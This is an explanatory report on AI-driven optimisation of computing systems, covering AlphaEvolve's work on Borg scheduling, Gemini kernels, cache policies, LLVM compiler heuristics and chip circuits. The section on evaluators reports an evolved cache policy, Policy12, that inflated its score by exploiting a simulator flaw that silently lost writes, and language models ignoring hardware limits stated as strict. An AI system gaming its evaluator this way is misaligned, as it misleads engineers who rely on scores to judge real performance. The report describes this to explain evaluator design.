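The 48-multiplication scheme saves one multiplication but adds many other operations. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, have cut these down considerably:

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Other operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 48 |
| Strassen's scheme twice, in its leanest form | 49 | 156 |
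| 48-multiplication scheme, 2025 | 48 | 315 |
| 48-multiplication scheme, October 2026 | 48 | 204 |

When the matrix entries are large blocks rather than single numbers, multiplications account for most of the work, so reducing them from 49 to 48 saves about 2%. Strassen's scheme already saves 23% over the ordinary method. Dumas and colleagues do not claim a measured speedup and leave timing experiments to future work.

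Memory traffic could easily cancel a 2% saving in multiplications. Suppose the blocks are 1,000×1,000 numbers at 8 bytes each, and the processor does a trillion operations per second and moves 100 gigabytes per second to and from memory. Doing one fewer block multiplication saves about 0.002 seconds. But the scheme also needs 48 more block operations than Strassen's, and moving up to 24 megabytes for each takes up to about 0.012 seconds in total. On these assumptions, the 48-multiplication scheme would be slower and would break even only for matrices with about 23,000 rows.

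Hardware can affect the speed of matrix multiplication far more than the number of multiplications does. GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026) describes how researchers at ETH Zurich used NVIDIA's B300, a chip designed mainly for AI that does four-bit arithmetic very quickly. They replaced one large high-precision matrix multiplication with dozens of small four-bit ones, which together ran up to 83 times as fast as the chip's own high-precision routine. Their method needs far more multiplications but runs them on the fastest part of the chip.

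Rounding error also limits fast schemes, because computers keep only a fixed number of digits and these schemes add and subtract large numbers that should cancel. For example, let a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 100,000,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the ordinary method gives the correct value of c₁₂, which is 1. In Strassen's scheme, b₁₂ − b₂₂ rounds to −100,000,000, so p₁ is −100,000,000, p₂ is 100,000,000, and their sum, c₁₂, is 0. Researchers can choose coefficients that reduce such errors, but this usually adds operations. The scheme in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) uses 284 other operations, 80 more than the version with the fewest.

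General-purpose numerical libraries such as OpenBLAS therefore still use the ordinary method, arranged so that each block of data stays in the processor's cache while the program reuses it. They mostly forgo even Strassen's 23% saving, so another 2% gives their developers little reason to change. No public report shows a major library using a scheme from AlphaTensor or AlphaEvolve, so both are at level 0 for this task.

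## AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

The 48-multiplication scheme has had little practical use, but AlphaEvolve, the system that found it, has also rewritten code that Google runs every day. AlphaEvolve is an offline search over programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe one round of the search:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a program to improve from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
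2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background that the engineer has supplied.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a stretch of the existing code and gives new code to put in its place.
4. The evaluator, an automatic test, runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, where they may seed later rounds.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps some that work differently, so the search does not get stuck on small variations of its current best. In 2025 AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve runs new programs on small, quick tests first, and only the promising ones go on to slower tests. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of samples from a language model and could change only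 one short function. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples and can edit whole files, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

An engineer has to supply a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be crude, but it must run, and comments in the code mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The evaluator scores each candidate program with one or more numbers to maximise. It has to catch incorrect programs as well as slow ones, because the rest of the system relies on its scores. Engineers can also add instructions, equations or research papers to the prompt.

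### Scheduling jobs with Borg

Borg is the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. When a machine runs out of one but still has plenty of the other, it cannot take more jobs, and the leftover resource is stranded.

For each new job, Borg first works out which machines could run it and then ranks them. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a function that helps with the ranking. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's function is

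score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ, so the function prefers machines on which the job would use both resources evenly. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
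| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The second machine scores worst because two such jobs would use all four of its cores and strand 48 GB of memory, whereas they would fill the first machine exactly. The third machine scores best because its resources are in the right proportion and it has the most room. Borg also has other objectives, so the job does not always go to the highest-scoring machine.

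The search started from the function that Google was already using. The evaluator ran each candidate in a simulator of Google's data centres, using historical snapshots of their workloads and capacity. The team then tested the best candidate on recent workloads not used in the search. It beat the existing function, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results and showed that the new function recovered an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. By May 2025 the function had been in production for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

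This is some of the best evidence for any learned method in computing infrastructure, because the baseline was Google's own production code and the final measurement came from live use. However, Google made the measurement itself and has not published the margin of error or how it separated the function's effect from other changes in the fleet. It has not published the old function either, so outsiders cannot tell how well engineers had tuned it.

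Google also considered a deep RL policy for the same task. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy, though they give no figures for the RL policy. Readable code matters in a scheduler because an engineer can work out the score by hand to see why a job went to a particular machine. Facebook had likewise reduced its video bitrate network to a short formula.

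A poor scoring function would also do limited damage, because Borg only uses it to rank machines that can already run the job. The function replaces one rule inside a human-written scheduler, which puts it at level 2 on the displacement scale.

### Kernels for Gemini

A kernel is a small program that does one computationally intensive operation on a chip such as a GPU or one of Google's TPUs. The kernel that AlphaEvolve improved multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by splitting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations around the multiplication. Engineers could either search for good tile sizes by experiment, repeating the search whenever a shape changed, or write a general rule, which took expert labour.

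AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, and its evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, then used half in the search and the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken about 5% of the training time, since a 23% speedup shortens the kernel's running time by about 19%.

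Google put this rule into production, so it is another level 2 replacement. The rule only changes how the kernel divides the work, so it cannot change the mathematical operation. The saving in engineers' time is less certain than the speedup, because Novikov and colleagues report that the time needed fell from several months to days, while Google DeepMind says it fell from weeks to days.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the central operation in most language models. It edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers do not normally change by hand. The kernel ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs ran 15% faster. The evaluator compared each candidate's results with those of the original code on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare cases, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every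 possible input. The result covers one configuration of one model on GPUs. Google has not said that it uses the faster version, so the result is at level 0 on the public evidence.

### Spanner and processor caches

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update that also covers compilers and chip design, described AlphaEvolve as a core part of the company's infrastructure. One of its new results concerns Spanner, Google's distributed database. Like RocksDB, Spanner stores data in sorted files and periodically merges them. This process, called compaction, writes old records to storage again. Write amplification is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount users asked to write. If users write 1 GB and the database writes 10 GB, the write amplification is 10.

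AlphaEvolve changed Spanner's compaction rules and cut write amplification by 20%, presumably compared with the earlier rules. Merging files less often also reduces write amplification, but reads then have to search more files. Google DeepMind does not report how the change affected reads, how it tested the new rules or how widely Spanner uses them. If the new rules are in live use, as the update seems to imply, they are at level 2.

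The update also credits AlphaEvolve with finding better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that had taken people months. This claim is almost certainly based on the experiment that Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in similar words in *ArchAgent*. ArchAgent used AlphaEvolve to design replacement policies for a processor's last-level cache, the final cache before main memory. Each candidate ran in ChampSim, a simulator that replays recorded programs, and was scored by how many instructions the processor completed per cycle. The search started from the code for Mockingjay, a leading human-designed policy published in 2022.

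The team ran the policies on recordings of 11 Google workloads and compared them with a processor that evicts the least recently used data:

| Policy | Origin | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay | Human design | −9.5% |
| SHiP | Older human design | +2.9% |
| Policy61 | Four-day search | +5.4% |
| Policy62 | Two-day search | +8.2% |

These results are for a four-core processor with prefetching, which loads data before a program requests it. The reported 5.3% gain is for Policy62 over SHiP. Policy62 dropped the main parts of Mockingjay and ended up close to SHiP, with a few improvements. For example, SHiP only learns whether a piece of data was useful when the cache evicts it, while Policy62 learns at every access and so adapts sooner.

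The claim about months of human work is an estimate. Gupta and colleagues did not have people design a policy for the same workloads, so nobody knows how well a team would have done. Their final test used longer recordings of the same 11 workloads used in the search, so it gives little evidence of how Policy62 would handle a different workload. Nobody has reported building it into a chip, so it is at level 0.

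The comparison on SPEC 2006 is stricter because researchers have studied those benchmark programs for years. AlphaEvolve took 18 days to beat Mockingjay by 0.9%, about the usual margin for a new human design. ArchAgent was three to five times as fast as the designers of the earlier policies, based on their own estimates of how long their work had taken. That figure leaves out some of the human work around the search. People limited each policy's storage to 48 kilobytes, checked by hand that the winning designs could be built in hardware, and turned features on and off to find out which ones helped.

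Results from two other systems suggest that the starting program has a lasting influence. *Agentic Architect* (2026) also started from Mockingjay and beat it by 0.55% on one core and 0.44% on four. Both policies slowed down sharply on Google recordings not used in the search, and the evolved policy was only about 1.2% better than Mockingjay there. In *CACHEFORGE* (2026), some human policies led to better results than others when used as starting points. ArchAgent avoided Mockingjay's weakness on Google's workloads only because its evaluator included them.

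### Open versions

Google has not published AlphaEvolve's code. OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of its main loop, and ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is a similar system designed to need fewer candidates. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested both, along with a third system called GEPA, on ten problems in computer systems. They gave each system 100 rounds per attempt and used either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro as the language model. Most searches took a few hours, and none cost more than about $30.

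Running a mixture-of-experts model involves deciding which GPU holds each specialised part, or expert, and revising that decision as demand changes. A program from an unnamed AI laboratory took 19.5 milliseconds to do this, while code that ShinkaEvolve found took 1.51 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The new code replaced a step-by-step loop with a zigzag pattern that the computer can calculate all at once. But ShinkaEvolve's average score on the task over three runs was below the human baseline, so the 13-fold speedup probably came from one of its better runs.

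The averages are mixed on other problems too. On a problem about renting cheap but unreliable cloud machines, GEPA did better than the best published human method, and OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve did worse. All three systems fell short of the human baseline on two of the ten problems, routing data between clouds and organising teams of AI agents. The experiments show that outsiders with modest budgets can get results like Google's on some problems, though in benchmarks and simulators rather than in production.

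The hours and dollars also leave out the work of defining the problem and building the evaluator, which took people a few hours to a few days. Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley surveyed more than 30 systems researchers and found that designing and evaluating solutions takes about 40% of a project's time. Even if a tool made that part instantaneous, with the rest unchanged, the whole project would be about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6).

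### Is the evolution necessary?

A simpler way to use a language model is to ask it for many programs and keep the best one. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared this with ShinkaEvolve. They also tested a sequential version of the sampling, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

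Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, and the sequential version did so on six. Each of these two simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems that required heuristics for hard optimisation tasks, which are closer to Borg's problem.

The prompt and the formulation of the problem mattered more than the search itself. ShinkaEvolve found the best known way to pack circles into a square in three runs out of three when its prompt included expert hints, and in one out of three with a minimal prompt. In another problem, where the aim was to make a certain number as small as possible, AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the comparison reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions,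 and all three methods got to 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the one from the search.

Novikov and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about AlphaEvolve. When they turned off evolution and gave the model the same starting program each time, results on two mathematical problems were much worse. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the sequential baseline also builds on earlier programs and only leaves out the selection of good ones. AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget. On one of the hardest problems, it arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402.

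Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets, and they cite later work in which a very simple method competed with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs. That seems plausible for many problems, but they tested only small budgets, with a single ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and could not run AlphaEvolve. The Borg function is only a few lines long, but nobody outside Google can check whether repeated sampling could have found it, because the simulator and workload records are private.

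### General release

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. The evaluator runs on the customer's own computers, which collect candidate programs from Google and send back their scores. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collected reports from companies that had used it before the release:

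- Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest machine-learning systems after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks.
- JetBrains, which makes programming tools, improved the performance of its code editors by 15% to 20%.
- FM Logistic shortened warehouse routes by 10.4% compared with a method that it had already optimised heavily.
- Kinaxis, which sells supply-chain software, cut running time by more than 90% on benchmark datasets and improved key measures of forecast accuracy by more than 22%.

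These reports show that AlphaEvolve is useful outside Google, but they give a poor idea of how often it works. The customers measured their own gains, Google chose which ones to publish, and the list contains no failures. Few reports describe the baseline in any detail. Some cover early trials. The chipmaker Infineon, for example, calls its first experiments very positive but gives no figure. All the reports come from the early-access programme, so they don't cover customers who started after the release.

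Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains describes a division of labour similar to Google's. JetBrains engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release, and AlphaEvolve makes it practical to test optimisations that used to take too much time.

### Cheap and trustworthy evaluators

AlphaEvolve works best when a computer can score thousands of candidates with little computation and the score is close to what the engineer wants. The Gemini kernel meets both conditions, because the evaluator measures running time on the chips that will run the code. Borg's simulator is a less direct measure, but Google had detailed records to test it with and could check its predictions against the fleet. Chip layout is harder, because AlphaChip's proxy cost is a poor guide to the finished chip's timing. Novikov and colleagues say the main limitation of their system is that it needs an automatic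 evaluator.

Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley give several reasons why computer systems suit this kind of search. Researchers can usually run a candidate on a typical workload and see whether it is faster. They can often easily check that a program still does its job, for example that a network router forwards every packet. The code that matters, such as the core of a scheduler, tends to be short enough for people to read.

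A search can also raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. In an early ArchAgent experiment, a candidate called Policy12 seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% without prefetching and 4% with it. Policy12 told the simulated cache not to store some writes. The simulator, ChampSim, does not support this and lost those writes, whereas in a real processor the data must eventually reach main memory. Losing them left more room in the cache for other data and gave the memory fewer writes to handle.

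ChampSim contains a check for this error, but the compiler removes it when it builds the simulator to run at full speed, as the search required. The simulator also replays only the timing of a recorded program and does not compute its results, so the lost data never produced a wrong answer. On a real processor, programs would have lost their data. Gupta and colleagues note that such simulators were designed for researchers acting in good faith.

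The language models sometimes ignored hardware limits that the prompt described as strict. An automatic check rejected programs with too many lines, but the team could not write a check for how much on-chip storage a policy would need, so people had to work that out.

Random noise in the scores is a subtler problem. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average, and a search that picks it will choose a candidate that was merely lucky. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they searched for ways to combine several language model calls to answer mathematics questions. The accuracy of the winning designs fell by more than 10 percentage points on new questions, compared with about 5 for a simple human-designed majority vote. Retesting the best fifth of the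 candidates with more repetitions produced a design that held up better on new questions.

Better evaluators can be slow. A full ChampSim run on a single-core benchmark can take more than 12 hours, so ArchAgent's search used much shorter runs, and some of the gains disappeared when the team ran the full test. Gupta and colleagues call for simulators that are better verified or closer to the real hardware. If those simulators are slower, the search can try fewer candidates.

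## Compiler heuristics

A compiler can translate a program in an enormous number of correct ways and has to pick one quickly, so its developers write heuristics for the choices. AlphaEvolve sped up one of Google's kernels by editing code that a compiler had already optimised, but Google has also applied learned methods to the compiler itself, first with neural networks and more recently with AlphaEvolve. Most of this work concerns LLVM, the open-source project whose C++ library contains AlphaDev's sorting routines. Google compiles its large, performance-critical services with LLVM, and Trofin notes in *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')* that even a 0.5% to 1% improvement matters a lot at that scale.

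### Inlining and register allocation

Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. Suppose a function has 10 instructions and a return, each call to it takes 3 instructions, and the compiler can delete the original once it has inlined every call:

| Situation | Instructions if separate | Instructions if inlined |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 14 | 10 |
| Five calls | 26 | 50 |
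| Five calls, each passing a constant that makes 8 of the 10 instructions unnecessary | 26 | 10 |

The third case is common. For example, a constant might switch off an optional feature, and the compiler can then drop that feature's code from each copy.

Inlining decisions also affect one another. *MLGO* (Qian and Trofin, 2022) gives an example in which foo calls bar and bar calls baz, and the code shrinks only if the compiler inlines both calls. Finding the best combination for a whole program is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large programs. Inlining for speed removes call overhead, but the larger code may not fit in the processor's instruction cache.

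Register allocation decides which values stay in the processor's registers. When a function needs more values than there are registers, the compiler evicts one to memory and adds instructions to store it and load it back. Evicting a value used in a loop that runs often slows the program far more than evicting one the program rarely uses. LLVM makes these decisions with hand-written rules.

### A network in place of the inlining rule

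Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, replaced LLVM's rule for inlining with a small neural network, with the aim of making programs smaller:

1. The compiler visits calls in a fixed order and first deals with any that it must or must not inline.
2. For each remaining call, it computes 11 numbers, such as how many places call the function and how many of the call's arguments are constants.
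3. The network returns yes or no.
4. LLVM's ordinary code carries out the inlining.

The team trained the network on more than 28,000 modules, or units of code, from one of Google's search applications. The network first learned to imitate LLVM's rule, much as Neo learned from an existing query optimizer. The team then compiled modules with the network and rewarded it for making them smaller than the old rule did. It gave one reward per module because LLVM inlines before it generates machine code, when the number of bytes each decision will save is still unknown.

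The team compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which make small random changes to a network's weights and move towards the versions that score better. The baseline was -Oz, LLVM's mode for producing the smallest code:

| Training method | Size reduction | Parallel workers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, small network | 4.95% | 100 | About 12 hours |
| Evolution strategies, small network | 3.74% | 488 | About 60 hours |
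| Evolution strategies, deeper network | 5.94% | 488 | About 150 hours |

The best result took about 60 times as many worker-hours as RL to save one more percentage point.

### What it took to ship

Because the network decides while the compiler is running, it is an online model. But the compiler finishes before anyone uses the program, so users never wait for the network, and engineers can test the compiled program before release. That makes a compiler an easier place for a neural network than a cache or a query optimizer. Trofin and colleagues still had several problems to solve:

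- Build systems reuse earlier results, so the same input must always produce the same output. The network's weights are therefore fixed, and no training happens while the compiler is in use.
- Compiling must stay fast. The team converted the network into machine code inside the compiler. Inlining took 10% longer on a large module, which adds about 1% to total compile time.
- A network can behave badly on unfamiliar code. A hard limit on how much a module may grow stops it from making later steps very slow.
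- Frequent retraining would put product teams off, so the network had to keep working as software changed.

If a bad decision blocks a release, an engineer can go back to an older network or to the hand-written rule for the affected module. The longer-term fix is to add the case to the training data and retrain. If that fails, the engineer has to work out which input the network is missing. Trofin and colleagues deliberately gave up on making the network's decisions understandable to people.

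### Results on other software

The savings carried over well to software other than the training program. Qian and Trofin report reductions of 3% to 7% on other software, and 6.3% on the C++ code of Fuchsia, a Google operating system. Trofin and colleagues also tested the networks four months later, when both the compiler and the programs had changed, and found somewhat smaller savings. In slides from a panel that included Google engineers, Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues (2022, *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*) put the largest saving at 20%, but warn that machine learning is "not a magical silver bullet".

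Google trained a network to choose which value to evict during register allocation. Qian and Trofin report that with it, a set of data-centre applications could handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second, and that the gain lasted for months after deployment.

Fuchsia adopted the inlining network in about 2020, and Chrome on Android followed in mid-2022, according to Trofin. Google also used the inlining network to fit cloud software into a fixed-size boot partition, and the register network for Search and Bigtable. *Magellan*, an October 2025 talk to LLVM developers by Chen, Novikov and colleagues, listed mobile Chrome, Fuchsia and Android's Google Search app as current users of the inlining network. Both networks are level 2 replacements, because each makes one decision inside a hand-built compiler.

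Smaller code is not always faster, so a network that reduces code size can be the wrong choice for a powerful phone. Developers of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, tried turning the network off in builds for high-end phones, in a change called *experiment: disable ML inliner on high-end builds*. The browser ran about 2% faster on the Speedometer 2.0 benchmark.

### Not the default

People who download LLVM get the hand-written rules. The project's *Machine Learning* documentation covers networks for only two heuristics, inlining for size and register eviction. To use one, a team must install a TensorFlow package, build its own copy of the compiler and point it to a trained network. LLVM is replacing the TensorFlow step with a method that needs no outside software. But in *mlgo AOT*, an entry in LLVM's issue tracker, mtrofin still treats shipping a "sufficiently good" network with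 the compiler as a future possibility. Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, has instructions for making a program smaller this way, which involve training a network, rebuilding LLVM with it and then recompiling.

Connecting other learned methods to LLVM can take even more work. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023) describes a common interface between compilers and networks, which its developers tried on four published methods. For some, they only had to change how the compiler and the network exchanged data, but for at least one they had to redesign the entire original framework.

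### Evolving the rule as code

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), the paper that followed the talk, describes using AlphaEvolve's language model to rewrite the C++ function that makes the inlining decision, so the compiler needs no neural network. The model leaves the numerical thresholds open, and a separate tuning program tries values for them. Each candidate goes into a rebuilt compiler, which compiles a Google search application, and the size of the compiled program is the candidate's score.

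The search started from a rule that never inlines anything. After a day and a half, when the model could use only 38 prepared inputs, its best rule made the application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's rule did. When the model could use any of LLVM's internal functions, the reduction was 5.23%. With the tuning program, the search passed 5% in about five hours, partly because changing a threshold does not require rebuilding the compiler. The share of failed candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

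One of the evolved rules is short enough to follow by hand. It inlines any function with fewer than 10 instructions, and any function with a single use and at most 150 instructions (the first row of the table of inlining examples). It also inlines fairly small functions that do not write to memory. For any other function, it computes a complexity score by adding 3 for each call or branch, 2 for each memory access and 1 for each simple operation. It inlines the function if the score is below 25 plus 10 for each constant argument.

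On more than ten production programs, the evolved rule cut size by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network that Google was using. The 8.79% result is almost certainly the source of the claim by Novikov and colleagues in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had "provided insights" for compiler strategies that reduced software's storage footprint by nearly 9%. That reduction is impressive compared with a hand-written rule, but a program that already used the network would shrink by only about 0.3% more. However, the evolved rule took only a short search to match a network that had needed extensive training.

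Speed was much harder to improve. Chen and colleagues timed Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, after building it with each candidate rule. Starting from the rule that never inlines, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to beat LLVM's rule in about a week. Gemini 3 Pro beat it, by 0.61%, only when it continued from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule. They report that gain only for Clang, the program that guided the search, so it may not carry over to other programs.

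AlphaEvolve's results for register allocation were weaker than the network's. It worked on a different decision, the order in which the compiler assigns values to registers, and ended with a rule that gives every value the same priority. This rule was 0.15% slower than LLVM's on a search workload. The small difference suggests that LLVM's elaborate hand-written priorities do little for that program.

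Derek (2026), replying on the comp.compilers discussion group, objected that Magellan only selects tuning parameters for a well-established optimisation and that the results have no error bars. The first objection understates what Magellan does, since the model wrote the logic as well as the parameter values. The second is a fair criticism of the 0.61% speed gain, because running times vary, but it matters less for code size, which is the same every time.

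### Code layout

Derek's first objection fits a later Google project better. Google's Propeller rearranges a finished program so that code that runs in sequence sits close together in memory. Its rule works only within individual functions. *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Magellan to extend the rule across functions. In Clang, two pieces of code that often run together were originally about 24 megabytes apart. Propeller brought them within 25 kilobytes of each other, and the new layout put them 0.2 kilobytes apart.

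Most of the published changes are to three numbers. The old rule never split a sequence of code to insert another piece, while the new one allows splitting sequences up to a limit of 213. The new rule also counts longer jumps, up to 3,059 bytes forwards instead of 1,024. AlphaEvolve also changed how the tool orders the finished sequences.

With the new layout, Clang ran 1.6% faster than with the best existing layout rule. When Ananda and colleagues kept each function's code together, the gain fell to about 0.3%, so most of it came from mixing code across functions. The same settings made no difference to Google Search, which has about 1.4 million functions. Retuning them for Search produced a 0.23% gain over the production layout. Trofin and colleagues had rejected tuned parameters in 2021 because, in their experience, values that suit one program often do not suit another. Ananda and colleagues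 do not report that Google has adopted the new layout, so it is at level 0 on the public evidence.

### Who maintains the result

| | Neural network | Evolved code |
|---|---|---|
| What the compiler contains | Trained weights, converted to machine code | Ordinary C++ |
| What a build needs | A trained network and extra tools | Nothing extra |
| How to fix a bad decision | Retrain, or add inputs and retrain | Edit the code, or search again |

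The evolved inlining rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. The comparison favors the evolved rule because LLVM's has to optimize for speed as well as size. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rule with the same scope might not be as concise.

The main advantage of evolved code is that a compiler engineer can maintain it without knowing any machine learning. Maintaining a network takes someone who can run the training system, which LLVM keeps outside the project because it depends on so much other software. Engineers can add an input without retraining, because LLVM lets an old network ignore new inputs, but before removing an input they must train a network that does not use it.

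The evolved rule is readable but can still be puzzling. For example, it raises the threshold by 80 for a function with a single use, but it has already inlined every such function with up to 150 instructions. A larger one scores above 150, so the bonus matters only when the call's arguments add many more points. A maintainer would have to work out whether the bonus is useful or left over from the search, and the model's comments, which label several steps a "Crazy Idea", do not help much.

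Google planned to offer its evolved rules to LLVM, according to the abstract of the talk *Toward Evolvable Compilers* (LLVM, 2025). The following month, Chen proposed a new compiler mode (*Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor*, 2025) that contained only the framework for an evolved rule and inlined nothing by default. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the neural network as the one in use, which puts the evolved inlining rule at level 0 at that time. If the 9% saving that Google announced in May came from programs it now ships, the rule has since reached level 2.

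## Circuits rewritten by language models for production chips

Language models can rewrite the code that describes a chip's circuits, in addition to the code inside a compiler. Circuits, like layouts, can't be changed after manufacture, so designers need to know that a new one works before they build it. They can prove this for many circuits, which makes rewriting circuits one of the safer uses of language models, which sometimes make mistakes. Google, OpenAI and AMD have adopted circuits that language models rewrote.

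### From hardware code to cells

Engineers describe a digital circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog or SystemVerilog. This description, called register-transfer-level code or RTL, specifies which values the circuit stores and how it computes new ones at each tick of the clock. The design then goes through several stages:

1. Engineers test the RTL in a simulator.
2. A synthesis program translates it into standard cells and estimates their total area and speed.
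3. Other software positions the cells and routes the wires between them.
4. Engineers check that signals still arrive in time when the chip is hot, when its voltage drops and when manufacturing is slightly off.
5. They send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out, and test the first chips that come back.

Synthesis simplifies logic well, but it has limited freedom to reorganise a computation once the RTL has fixed its structure. 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit integers and adds up the products. A tree of adders can do this in four levels. If the whole job doesn't fit into one tick, the circuit needs registers partway through to hold the unfinished results, and their position matters:

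| Position of the registers | Values to store | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| After the multiplications | 16 values of 16 bits | 256 |
| After the first level of additions | 8 values of 17 bits | 136 |
| After the second level | 4 values of 18 bits | 72 |
| After the third level | 2 values of 19 bits | 38 |

Placing the registers later in the circuit requires fewer of them but leaves more work for the first clock cycle, so the best placement depends on the clock speed. A language model that edits RTL can try many arrangements and use the synthesis program to score them.

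### Proving that nothing changed

Even a simple circuit can have too many possible inputs to test them all. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. An equivalence checker treats the old and new circuits as logical formulas and tries to prove that no input makes their outputs differ. If it succeeds, engineers know the circuits are equivalent without having to trust the language model or follow its reasoning.

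The proof is harder when registers move, because the two circuits no longer store the same values at the same time. The checker has to match the states of one circuit to those of the other, then show that the circuits behave alike after any permitted sequence of inputs. Leiphone describes the kind of bug this can catch. A circuit may have to hold a result until the next circuit is ready for it. If a rewrite has removed the register that held the result, new data can overwrite it, but tests without such a pause would still pass. The checker may also run out of time before reaching an answer, much as Microsoft's SQL checker returned "unknown" for many query rewrites.

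An equivalence check doesn't show that a new circuit is better, and a circuit that passes keeps any bug in the original. The check also works only where the behaviour is supposed to stay the same. It suits arithmetic very well, but it could not have vetted ArchAgent's cache policies, since a new policy is meant to evict different data.

### PrefixRL

NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to arithmetic circuits before language models could do this work. In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained agents to design adders, which are hard to build well because a carry out of the lowest column of a 64-bit sum can affect the highest. Passing carries along one column at a time takes 63 combining cells in sequence. Combining neighbouring columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes only six levels, since 2⁶ is 64, but one standard arrangement of this kind uses 192 cells. An enormous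 number of arrangements lie between these two, each with its own balance of area and delay.

The agents learned without examples of human designs. Each circuit they built went through synthesis, so they trained on the area and delay of real cells. These measurements are more faithful than AlphaChip's proxy cost, which left out timing, although they are still taken before routing. At equal delay, the agents' 32-bit adders were up to 16.0% smaller than earlier designs, and their 64-bit adders up to 30.2% smaller.

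NVIDIA uses PrefixRL to design the arithmetic units of its GPUs, which makes it a level 2 replacement. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, describes the resulting circuits as "bizarre" and 20% to 30% better than human designs. One 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than the equivalent from standard design software. Another RL system, NVCell, lays out standard cells. It does overnight on one GPU what used to take eight engineers about ten months, and its cells match or beat human ones on area, power and delay. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA is still a long way from designing chips without human input.

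### AlphaEvolve's circuits for TPUs

Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for a circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already optimised it heavily. Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve found and removed bits the circuit did not need. For example, a 12-bit register wastes two bits if its value never exceeds 1,000. TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

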